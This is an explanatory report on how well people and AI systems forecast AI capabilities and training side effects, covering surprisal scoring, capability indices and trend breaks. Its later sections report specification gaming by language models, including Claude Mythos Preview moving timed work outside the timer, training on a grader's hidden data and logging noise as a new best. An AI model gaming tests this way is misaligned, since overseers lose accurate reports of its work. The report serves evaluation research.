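| Who answers | Right, if only the selected effect counts | Right, if any real effect counts |
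|---|---|---|
| Random guesser | 12.5% | 50% |
| 21 researchers | 21% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest AI auditor | 57% | 86% |
| Someone who always answers "resists shutdown" | 12.5% | At least 67% |

The researchers beat random guessing by 8 points under the original scoring and by 13 under the new one. The 95% intervals around these margins are about 14 points wide, so the researchers probably had some skill, but not much. They did no better than someone who ignored the data and always answered that the model would resist shutdown more often, which was true for 67% of the datasets. Ye and colleagues suspect that resistance rose so frequently because the original model often answered questions about its shutdown with a stock refusal or disclaimer, and almost any further training made it more willing to discuss the subject.

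GPT-5.6 Sol also benefited from this common effect, because it usually answered "resists shutdown" when it did not name the selected effect. That answer accounts for most of its gain from the rescoring. Its 57% under the original scoring is therefore the better evidence of skill, since always giving the same answer would have scored only 12.5%. It still did far better than the researchers. Size alone does not explain its success, because across the whole collection the largest of the three GPT-5.6 versions was the most accurate on only some kinds of dataset.

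### Feeling surprised and being wrong

After the researchers made their predictions, Ye and colleagues revealed the answers and asked them to rate how surprising each effect was from 1 to 5. Effects that all three AI auditors had predicted averaged 2.7, and those that all three had missed averaged 3.4. The correlation between the ratings and the automated score was only 0.21, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and it fell to 0.15 when the automated score also gave credit for any real effect. The researchers' accuracy also followed the automated score, falling from 24 points above chance on the easiest datasets to 5 points above chance on the hardest.

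The researchers rated their surprise after seeing the answers, so hindsight bias may have made the ratings more alike, although they had just committed themselves to a guess. Ye and colleagues had also asked them beforehand how confident they were, and the more confident predictions were more often right. But the researchers mostly chose "educated guess". Someone whose expectation is that weak has little reason to be surprised by any answer, which may be another reason the ratings varied so little.

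The most surprising effects were also the least likely to appear in other models. Ye and colleagues trained five other models on every dataset. Effects that the AI auditors had predicted appeared in all five 84% of the time, compared with 53% for effects that every auditor had missed. Some of the missed effects may have been accidents of a single training run, which nobody could have predicted by reading the data. When Ye and colleagues retrained the original model on 540 datasets from a later version of the collection, only 66% again produced the selected effect strongly enough to meet their criterion. Most of the datasets that failed had produced only a weak effect the first time.

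Results on emergent misalignment also depend on experimental details. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect and found that a few well-behaved training examples seemed to remove it almost at once, largely because of a difference in response length. When the researchers removed that difference, the examples no longer worked so easily. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the measured rate of misalignment depends on which model judges the answers and where the researchers set the threshold. An evaluator surprised by a result should therefore repeat the training or the test before concluding anything about the model.

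### Deciding whether anything will happen

Ye's auditors knew that every dataset had an effect and, in the main test, which eight effects were possible. A developer about to train a model knows neither. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sets a task closer to the developer's. It has more than 5,000 questions, each of which names a model, a set of training data and a type of failure, such as deception or telling users what they want to hear. The forecaster gives the probability that training will clearly increase that failure. Chen and colleagues then trained the models and measured the failures with multiple-choice questions. They tested the forecasters on the five most capable models and on datasets they had set aside.

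One of their measures, AUROC, is how often a forecaster gave a higher probability to a case where the failure increased than to a case where it did not. Guessing gives 0.5. Seventeen leading AI models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when Chen and colleagues simply asked them for a forecast. When they asked each target model to predict the effects of its own training, the score was 0.45. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did well in Ye's study, was right 48.8% of the time on a set of questions where half the answers were yes. The two studies used different data, but their results may differ mainly because choosing among known effects is easier than predicting whether there will be an effect.

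Chen and colleagues got much better forecasts, with an AUROC of 0.80, by dividing the task into parts. An AI model rates how coherently the data pushes towards the failure in question and how broadly it pushes towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula, fitted to earlier cases, then combines these ratings with how often that type of failure increases and how often the model under study already shows it.

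They also gave the same four numbers to GPT-5.6 Sol and let it combine them itself. It ranked the cases almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.785, but its probabilities were poor. Its Brier score, or average squared error, was 0.206, compared with 0.134 for the formula. The failure increased in about 22% of the test cases, so a forecaster who answered 22% every time would score

$$0.22 \times 0.78 \approx 0.17$$

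which is better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. An evaluator who measured surprise against its probabilities would record many surprises that came from bad calibration and had nothing to do with the models under test.

Developers can anticipate such effects from a model's internal activity as well as from its training data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning and found that it could be used to predict the model's alignment scores on those questions afterwards. An outsider who has only the training data cannot make such measurements.

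### Picking the better research idea

Researchers have trouble predicting experiments in their own fields, too. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 experts in natural language processing on 45 pairs of research ideas from published papers. For each pair, five experts with a relevant background judged which idea had performed better on a set of benchmarks, spending nine minutes on average. The majority was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%). Even when Wen and colleagues counted only the expert who had done best on each topic, whom they picked using the results, accuracy was just 60%.

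The experts largely lacked a shared expectation, rather than sharing a wrong one. On average, an expert's answer matched the majority of their group 75% of the time, compared with 69% for five people tossing coins. The coin-toss figure is above 50% because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. A statement that "experts expected" one of these ideas to win would therefore have described little more than how a few people happened to vote.

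Off-the-shelf AI models also did no better than chance. Wen and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up related papers. It got 29 of the 45 pairs right, and 77% of a larger test set of 1,585. Forty-five pairs are too few to be sure that the model is better than the experts, but its result on the larger set shows that the outcomes were partly predictable from written descriptions. The experts' failure on the 45 pairs therefore doesn't show that the results were unforeseeable.

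Wen and colleagues also had to guard against hindsight, since a model may have read the results during training. They made sure that at least one idea in every test pair had appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and they let the model look up only papers from before that date. An evaluator who forgot to record a forecast can take a similar precaution by asking an older AI model whose training data ended before anyone knew the result. People who know the result can't forget it to give an unbiased estimate of what they would have expected. The wording of the question could still give the result away to the model, so the question would need decoys like those in the emergent misalignment survey.

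### Forecasts that have come due

Forecasts about AI progress over several years are a harder test, and enough of them can now be checked. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 domain experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with the outcomes of the 38 questions settled by 2025. On three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had assigned probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that AI systems reached. They had assigned a probability of 2.3% to an AI gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The domain experts did better, assigning 8.6% to the Olympiad result and an average of 24.6% across all four outcomes.

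If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a probability of about 1 in 30,000 that all of them would happen. But all four depended on the same general progress in AI, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. For the same reason, an evaluator should be careful about counting ten surprises when a new model exceeds expectations on ten tests.

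Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other continuing the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow trends or rare events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it still did not beat the trend rule. A panel is therefore a better baseline than one designer's intuition, and extending the trend in past results may be as good as a panel.

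Forecasters did better when predicting a single year of progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for a very difficult mathematics benchmark was 40%, and the best AI system scored 40.7%. The main exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. Claude Mythos Preview's sharp improvement the following spring was also in hacking.

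In biology, forecasters have erred in both directions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, a few months after the survey. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8% on the test, while individual virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties.

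The test was in writing, however, and forecasters overestimated how well novices would do in practical work. A nonprofit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had language models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict the results, as described in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with language models would complete all three tasks, but 5.2% did. Of those with only the internet, 6.6% did, a difference that could easily be chance. Virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40%. Superforecasters expected 16%.

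Both results surprised the experts, but the first suggested that language models were more dangerous than expected and the second suggested that they were less dangerous. Parry and colleagues could measure how much the second result changed people's minds because they asked about the risk of a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 both before and after revealing it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Without the earlier answers, hindsight bias would have made it hard to tell how much anyone had learned.

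### What a designer's surprise is worth

These records put a limit on what "unanticipated by its designers" can tell an evaluator. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an effect is dangerous, given that it surprised someone, is

$$P(\text{danger} \mid \text{surprise}) = \frac{P(\text{surprise} \mid \text{danger})\;P(\text{danger})}{P(\text{surprise})} \le \frac{P(\text{danger})}{P(\text{surprise})}$$

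The inequality holds because the probability that a dangerous effect is surprising is at most 1. Learning that an effect is surprising can therefore raise the probability that it is dangerous by a factor of at most 1/P(surprise).

The researchers in Ye's study failed to name the selected effect 79% of the time, so their surprise can multiply the probability of danger by at most about 1.3. If one side effect in ten were dangerous, learning that an effect had surprised one of them would raise the probability that it was dangerous from 10% to at most 13%. GPT-5.6 Sol missed 43% of the selected effects, which gives a limit of 23%. The probability would reach these limits only if every dangerous effect were surprising. If dangerous effects are no more surprising than harmless ones, the probability stays at 10%.

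The 79% comes from a collection that Ye and colleagues built to contain surprising effects, so it overstates how often researchers misjudge training in general. Most effects of training are unsurprising, such as a model getting better at French after training on French text. If such effects are included, surprise becomes much rarer and the ceiling rises. But surprise would then mainly separate intended effects from side effects. It would still do little to help evaluators tell dangerous side effects from harmless ones, which is what they need to do.

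Designers may predict better than Ye's volunteers because they know more about their own models. But Anthropic's knowledge of Claude Opus 4.7 did not prevent the side effect it found after releasing the model. Few developers have published enough forecasts for anyone to calculate how often they are right. Until they do, when an ability is reported to have surprised its designers, outsiders cannot tell whether such surprises happen once a year or with every model.

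## Scoring how far a result departs from the forecast

If a developer wrote down probabilities before each test, an evaluator could score every result against them and see how often the developer was badly wrong. Without recorded probabilities, the evaluator can still measure how far a new model's results depart from the trend in earlier models' results. Either measure can mislead someone who doesn't know how often it comes out high by chance.

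### Surprisal

The surprisal of a result is the negative logarithm of the probability p that the forecast gave it:

$$s = -\log_2 p$$

The unit is the bit. A result with a probability of one half has a surprisal of one bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. Suppose that a forecaster divides the possible scores on a test of hacking skill into four bands:

| Share of tasks the model solves | Forecast probability | Surprisal if it happens |
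|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 60% | 0.7 bits |
| 20% to 40% | 30% | 1.7 bits |
| 40% to 70% | 8% | 3.6 bits |
| Over 70% | 2% | 5.6 bits |

The same event can have a different surprisal for each observer. When an AI won a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, the surprisal was 5.4 bits for the superforecasters, who had given it a 2.3% chance, and 3.5 bits for the domain experts, who had given it 8.6%.

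Surprisal also depends on the width of the bands. If the forecaster split the lowest band into twenty equally likely ones, each would have a probability of 3%, and an ordinary result would score 5.1 bits instead of 0.7. The evaluator therefore has to fix the bands before the test, and can't compare surprisals between tests that use different bands.

The score also doesn't show whether a model did better or worse than forecast. If a forecaster gave 2% to the lowest band, a model that did badly enough to land there would score 5.6 bits. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities should therefore record whether the result was above or below the forecast.

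### The forecaster who is never caught out

A forecaster can avoid large surprisals by spreading probability evenly across the possible outcomes. Someone who gives each of the four bands 25% scores 2 bits whatever happens. If an evaluator investigated only results above 3 bits, a developer could submit this forecast for every test and never trigger an investigation.

The forecaster's average surprisal over many tests, known as the average log score, exposes this. Suppose that results really do fall into the four bands 60%, 30%, 8% and 2% of the time. A forecaster who gives those probabilities will average

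$$0.6(0.74) + 0.3(1.74) + 0.08(3.64) + 0.02(5.64) \approx 1.37 \text{ bits}$$

No other set of probabilities would give a lower average. An overconfident forecaster, who puts 97% on the lowest band and 1% on each of the others, does worse than someone who knows nothing:

| Forecaster | Largest possible surprisal | Average surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the true frequencies | 5.6 bits | 1.37 bits |
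| Gives every band 25% | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Puts 97% on the lowest band | 6.6 bits | 2.68 bits |

The difference between 1.37 and 2 would nearly always be visible after about twenty tests, but not after two or three, so a developer that publishes few forecasts can still make them vague without being detected.

An evaluator needs both the surprisal of a single result and the forecaster's average surprisal, which measures how well the forecaster usually predicts. A surprisal of 5.6 bits is better evidence of something unusual if the forecaster normally averages 1.4 bits than if the forecaster averages 2.7.

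### A hundred tests at once

Developers run many tests on every new model. If each of 100 independent tests has a 2% chance of a result in its top band, the chance that at least one such result turns up is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

The evaluator should expect two such results on average, even if every forecast was perfectly calibrated. A report that mentions only the most surprising result will therefore nearly always contain something that looks remarkable.

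A stricter threshold would reduce these false alarms. The evaluator could react only to results with a probability below about 0.05%, or 11 bits of surprise, which would keep the chance of any false alarm across 100 tests to 5%. But a forecast whose smallest probability is 2% can't produce 11 bits, and few people can reliably tell a one-in-2,000 event from a one-in-200 event. The evaluator could instead count the surprises. If the forecasts were right, six or more results in the 2% bands would occur in 100 tests less than 2% of the time.

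Both calculations assume that the tests are independent, but tests of AI models, like the AI questions in the 2022 forecasting tournament, mostly depend on the same general progress. If all 100 tests were perfectly correlated, the chance of any surprise would be only 2%, but a surprise would appear on all 100 at once. Evaluators can deal with this by combining the tests into a single score and checking whether that score departs from the forecast.

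### How a capability index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the two indices that matter most here. It gives each model m a capability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumes that

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. A computer adjusts the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the actual ones. The predictions depend on capability and difficulty only through the difference between them, so Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

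The method can compare models that never took the same benchmark. Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 1, a hard one has a difficulty of 2, and both have a slope of 4. One model takes only the easy benchmark and scores 88%, which implies a capability of about 1.5. Another takes only the hard one and scores 50%, which implies a capability of 2. The second model is more capable, despite its lower score. The difficulties come from the scores of other models that took both benchmarks.

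Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The estimated capability was 1.60 for the original GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. These estimates form a fairly straight line over time, which the formula doesn't assume because it doesn't use dates.

A single number can't capture every difference between models. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The number also depends too heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of equal difficulty roughly doubles its weight without adding any information about the models. An index built mostly from coding tests will jump when models get better at coding, but may barely move when they get better at something dangerous that few of its benchmarks cover.

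### Deciding that a trend has broken

A trend break is a result outside what the earlier rate of progress implies. To look for one, Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, which they used a computer to find, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. They counted a ratio of 2 or more as an acceleration.

Ho and colleagues tested the method on simulated data. When they doubled the rate of progress, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. When they left the rate alone, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the conditions. If one period in ten contained a real acceleration and the method caught every one, it would raise 10 correct alarms and about 34 false ones over 100 periods, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be right. The researchers recommend using it only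 to decide what to investigate further.

On real data, the method placed a breakpoint in April 2024, after which progress ran 1.95 times as fast as before. This was just below the threshold for an alarm, so the method did not raise one. It would have done so with a threshold of 1.9.

The result also depends on the shape of trend the evaluator expects. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight possible shapes, from a single straight line to a curve that rises to infinity. It fitted each shape to the data up to some date, checked its predictions for the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the process. On three of four measures, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models (which write out intermediate steps before they answer) and one for all other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved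 two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks with few attempts allowed, a single line predicted best.

Anyone who extended a single trend line from 2023 would have kept underestimating reasoning models. Most of these models would have seemed ordinary against a second line for reasoning models, but nobody could have drawn that line before they existed. Several other curves also predicted well on each measure, so evaluators could reasonably disagree about how far a new model departs from the trend.

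### Claude Mythos Preview on Anthropic's index

The most closely studied departure is Claude Mythos Preview's, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic had begun to track its rate of progress because its safety policy sets a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company adapted Epoch AI's public version of the index, using about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores therefore can't be compared with the public ones.

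Anthropic kept only those of its models that scored higher than all its previous ones, and used each model's best-scoring configuration. Like Ho and colleagues, it then divided the slope after a breakpoint by the slope before it, but it chose the breakpoints itself, using each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3.

So wide a range is to be expected when one model jumps. Suppose that an index normally rises by 15 points a year, that all earlier models lie exactly on the line, and that the newest lies 6 points above it. If the later slope is simply the slope from the breakpoint to the newest model, the ratio depends heavily on how long ago the breakpoint was:

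| Breakpoint | Normal rise since then | Actual rise | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months ago | 2.5 points | 8.5 points | 3.4 |
| 5 months ago | 6.25 points | 12.25 points | 2.0 |
| 12 months ago | 15 points | 21 points | 1.4 |

The jump is the same in every row. Anthropic's highest ratio likewise came from the latest breakpoint, at Claude Opus 4.6, which it had released only two months before. A steadier measure is the distance above the old line. In its system card for the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic put the old slope at about 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above the line. That is roughly five months of progress:

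$$\frac{5.8}{13.6} \times 12 \approx 5.1 \text{ months}$$

Anthropic also ran a check that any measure of this kind needs. For each earlier model, it refitted the whole index using only the data available on the day of release, to see whether that model had looked like a break from the trend at the time. If every new model looks like a break at release but fits the trend later, another apparent break means little. The system card describes this check but gives no results, so readers can't tell how unusual the jump was by this standard. The old trend also rested on only eight models, so even if none of them had looked like a break, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 31%.

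Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, since a different but equally reasonable set could raise or lower Mythos Preview's score. The company removed whole families of benchmarks in turn and found the slope ratio relatively stable. To get error bars, it also refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. The error bars were large for Mythos Preview, partly because most benchmarks had become too easy to measure it precisely. In a later version of the index, they extended 2.7 points below its score. Lowering the score by that amount still leaves the model about three points above the old line, so it probably was ahead of trend, though this ignores uncertainty about the line itself.

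Anthropic had published no probabilities for the model's score, so none of these figures is a surprisal. Someone could work one out afterwards from how far earlier models scattered around the line. If the scatter followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points, a model would land at least 5.8 points above the line about once in 500 times, which is 9 bits. With a standard deviation of 4 points, it would do so about once in 14 times, or 3.8 bits. Eight models are too few to tell which standard deviation is closer.

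### What the next models showed

A single high point can mean that progress has sped up, or that it jumped once and will continue at the old rate. Only results from later models can show which happened. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days after it announced Mythos Preview, and placed it about one point above the old line, well within the usual scatter. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7*, a page of results from the public index, also shows little change, with a score of 157 against 156 for Opus 4.6. The best score on that index has since reached 173.

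However, Opus 4.7 is weak evidence about the trend. It scored lower than Mythos Preview, so it set no new high and was not used to calculate the slope ratio. Mythos Preview also had little time to speed up work on Opus 4.7, which was released soon after it.

Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, was a better test. Anthropic scored it at 161.3 points, compared with 158.9 for Mythos Preview, and concluded that the old trend had continued after a single upward shift. The gain of 2.4 points is consistent with that conclusion, since a rate of 13.6 points a year would add about 2.3 points in the nine weeks between the two models.

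But nine weeks is too short to rule out a doubling in the rate of progress, which would have put Mythos 5 at about 163.6, inside its 95% interval of 157.3 to 165.4. A rate 4.3 times as fast would have put it at about 169, outside that interval. Anthropic's results therefore count strongly against the highest slope ratio it reported in April, but hardly at all against the lowest.

In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1 and became the first Opus model clearly above the old trend line, which Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 had roughly matched. Anthropic called the picture "not conclusive" and did not interpret the score as a further acceleration. An evaluator who had to decide in April whether the trend had changed would still have had no clear answer three months later.

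### Seven months ahead in hacking

A general index is a blunt tool for judging a model whose most worrying skill was in one field. Epoch AI therefore built a separate index from cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit known weaknesses in software. It compared each new model with the straight line that models had followed since early 2025:

| Model | Months ahead of trend | 90% interval |
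|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 | 3 to 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 1 to 5 |

Both intervals exclude zero, so both models were probably ahead of the trend. The intervals overlap, so these figures alone do not prove that Mythos Preview was further ahead than its rival, although Epoch AI judged it much better at writing exploits. The interval for Mythos Preview also includes five months, the lead implied by its general score, so its hacking skill may have been no further ahead of the trend than its other abilities. This comparison is rough because Anthropic measured its model against its own earlier models, while Epoch AI measured against the whole field.

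At first, some commentators saw no gap between the two models, partly because Anthropic had let some testers use an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview that was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic's partner organisations received in April was much stronger. People who compared scores without checking the version therefore reached a conclusion that was right only for the early checkpoint.

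The other reason was that many of the benchmarks were saturated, meaning that the best models already scored close to the maximum. The index's formula shows how this hides progress. On a benchmark with a slope of 4, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 98.2%, and one 1.5 units above it scores 99.8%. At the rate Ho and colleagues measured, an improvement of half a unit takes most of a year but adds less than two percentage points to the score. The gap became clear only when researchers published harder tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

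The real maximum may also be well below 100%. ExploitGym contains 898 real weaknesses, but its developers estimated that only 60% to 70% of them would let an attacker run code of their choice. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as a perfect score. A model that succeeded on 520 of the 898 would have a raw score of 58%, but that would be about 89% of the estimated maximum. Epoch AI found that its results changed little with any ceiling of 50% or more.

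An evaluator should record the exact version of the model and check before the test that the benchmark is not saturated. On a saturated benchmark, a forecast of "95% or above" will nearly always be right, so the evaluator can't tell from the low surprisal whether the model has improved.

### What a large departure leaves open

A high surprise score may come from the test itself. Anthropic tested how much a model could speed up the training of a small language model, and later found that the test had run on several types of processor, which affected the results. When it repeated the test on a single type, Opus 4.7's speed-up rose from about 35-fold to 51-fold, while Opus 4.6's hardly changed. Someone who had forecast 35-fold for Opus 4.7 would have recorded a large surprise at the second result, even though the model was the same.

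Records from outside the laboratory have the same problem. Epoch AI found that in May 2026, the number of serious software vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations was 262% above its 2025 level. The rise began when Anthropic gave some of them access to Mythos Preview, which came with up to $100 million in credits for using the company's models. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. In curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability.

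Even when a departure from the forecast is real, its size does not identify the cause. Anthropic wrote that the slope of its index "does not, on its own, tell us why" progress had sped up. It relied on interviews with its researchers to argue that the gains came from human work rather than AI assistance.

The size of a departure also does not measure danger. On Anthropic's index, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are statistically indistinguishable and equally far ahead of the old trend. Yet when Anthropic asked them to exploit known flaws in the Firefox browser, with some of its defences removed, Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 221 of 250 attempts and Opus 5 in 131. A forecaster who had seen what Mythos Preview could do might have given a 90% chance that its successor, Mythos 5, would succeed in most attempts. Mythos 5's success would then have had a surprisal of only 0.15 bits.

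## Finding out where an unforeseen ability came from

When a model beats its forecast, the developer still has to find out why, because surprise is poor evidence of how an ability arose. All training is optimisation, which means repeatedly adjusting a system so that it scores higher on a chosen measure, and optimisation regularly produces results that the people who set it up did not foresee. People who treat surprise as a warning often assume instead that surprising abilities arise differently from expected ones, so that surprise could separate emergence from ordinary optimisation.

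### Four sources of an unexpected result

An unexpectedly high score can have four causes. The test may be faulty, so the score rises without any new ability. The developer may have trained the model for the ability without the forecaster knowing. The ability may be a by-product of other training. Or earlier models may already have had the ability, and evaluators have only now found the prompts, tools or computing power that bring it out.

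| Source | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Faulty test | The gain disappears when evaluators repair the test or exclude attempts that exploited it |
| Training aimed at the ability | The training contained similar tasks, and a model trained without them lacks the gain |
| By-product of other training | The gain remains in a model trained without any tasks aimed at it |
| Old ability newly brought out | An older model makes the same gain under the new test conditions |

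Outsiders can often check whether the test was faulty or earlier models already had the ability, because they need only the test and access to the models. Finding out whether the ability was trained deliberately or arose as a by-product requires knowing what the training contained and, ideally, repeating it without the suspected part. One result can also have several sources. For example, a new model might be slightly better than the old one, have better tools, and cheat on a few questions.

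### Surprises from digital evolution

Digital evolution is optimisation that imitates natural selection. A program generates many candidate designs, keeps those that score best on a measure called the fitness function, and varies them at random to produce the next generation. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of experiments that surprised the researchers who ran them.

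In the 1990s Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures to evolve ways of moving over land, and scored them on average speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid and fell over instead of evolving useful limbs. Falling gave them a high average speed, and some added a somersault to travel further.

Another researcher, Krcah, bred creatures to jump, and at first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some became towers that never moved. To close this loophole, Krcah instead measured how far the creature's lowest block rose from the ground, and some scores improved almost tenfold. Krcah was surprised to find a second loophole. The new creatures had a heavy head on a long pole, and they kicked off and toppled head first, so that the foot of the pole swung high into the air.

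In other cases the fault was in the simulation. Feldt tried to evolve a system for stopping aircraft as they landed on a carrier, expecting it to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. The evolved designs applied forces too large for the computer to store, so the numbers rolled over to zero and the simulator scored the landings as perfectly gentle stops.

The problems in Charles Ofria's experiment are the closest to those of testing AI. He wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving faster reproduction, so he tested every mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction sped up anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received them. When Ofria varied the inputs, the organisms evolved to only sometimes perform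 the tasks that sped up reproduction, so some of them passed the test by chance.

Each of these behaviours surprised the researchers, but each was a direct product of optimisation, because the program kept the designs that scored best. Lehman and colleagues think the most common cause of surprise in their field is probably a fitness function that fails to capture what the experimenter wanted. Their collection can't show how often such surprises occur, because they asked colleagues for surprising stories and chose the best of 90, but it shows that experienced researchers in many laboratories have been surprised. Not every surprise was a sign of a loophole, since some evolved designs did what the researchers wanted, and did it better than anyone had thought possible.

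No one could have discovered what had gone wrong from the scores alone, because they looked like success. Krcah understood the tenfold improvement only after watching the creatures move.

### Models that game their tests

Language models exploit loopholes too, a problem known as specification gaming or reward hacking. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) define it as an action that scores highly but that developers or users did not intend. They built eight settings, each with a loophole. In one, a model has to write code that passes a set of checks, one of which expects a wrong answer. The model can withdraw and submit nothing, so if it passes every check, it has gamed the specification. In another, a model acting as a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. Every leading model they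 tested gamed the specification in most of the settings.

The researchers also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good outputs. The rate of gaming rose by between 32% and 170%. On average it quadrupled in the coding settings and rose by 43% in the others. Some of this increase came from greater ability, because in a few settings the earlier models could not get far enough to cheat. But the training had used mathematics and coding problems, and presumably none of the developers wanted it to make their models game specifications, so the increase was a by-product of ordinary optimisation.

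An informed observer can now predict that a new reasoning model will game some of its tests, but not which ones. *Every Model Cheats* (2026), a study of cheating on hacking tasks, reports that the evaluation organisation METR found leading models gamed 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and over 30% on another. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 games with planted loopholes and found that a model's behaviour in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another.

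Claude Mythos Preview used two methods of cheating Anthropic had not seen before in these tests. In one test, the model had to speed up the training of a small language model. It found a function that ran outside the timed part of the program and moved all the relevant computation into it, so the timed part only had to look up the result. In another test, it had to forecast a series of numbers. It found the data the grader would use to score the forecasts and trained its forecasting program on that data.

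Anthropic was already checking every transcript for cheating, so it expected cheating of some kind. The two methods were "new" only in the sense that earlier models had not used them. But the testers had left both loopholes open, so they probably had not foreseen either method. If reinforcement learning made the model more inclined to cheat, as it did in the four pairs of models, then ordinary optimisation produced both surprises.

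Surprise at an ability doesn't show whether it emerged as a by-product of training or was optimised for. People fail to foresee some behaviour that training directly rewards, and they foresee many by-products, such as good grammar.

### Ruling out a faulty test

Loopholes are common enough that evaluators should check for them before looking for any other explanation. For *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a dataset of tasks that AI agents can cheat on, researchers told several models to look for ways to pass 1,860 tasks without doing the intended work. They confirmed that 331 of the tasks, or 18%, could be passed this way. If a model can honestly solve half of such tasks, and cheats on every hackable task that it can't solve, it will score

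$$0.50 + 0.18 \times 0.50 = 0.59$$

Forecasters expected a top score of 62% on the hacking test Cybench for 2025, but the best system scored 82%. *Every Model Cheats* reports cheating on this test. That report doesn't show that cheating contributed to the 82%, but an evaluator would have to rule it out before treating the extra 20 points as skill.

*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, looked for exploits using a procedure that other evaluators could copy. AI reviewers read every attempt, and people then checked each finding against the commands, the instructions and the grader. A finding counted as an exploit only if the agent had carried it out and the commands showed its purpose, as when an agent edited the program that collected the scores. The agent's written reasoning could support a finding but wasn't required, because models differ greatly in how much of their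 reasoning they reveal.

Luck can also produce a new record. When a user asked Mythos Preview to make code run faster, the model finished its improvements and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated the same code. The typical running time was about 7.58 microseconds. The model recorded one run of 7.473 microseconds as "NEW BEST", but the apparent gain of 1.4% was noise.

A fault in an earlier test can make a new model look more surprising than it is. Anthropic discovered that its tests had limited models to 200,000 tokens of text at a time, even if they could handle a million, so it retested Claude Opus 4.6 before comparing it with Mythos Preview. Otherwise, it might have attributed gains from fixing the test to the new model.

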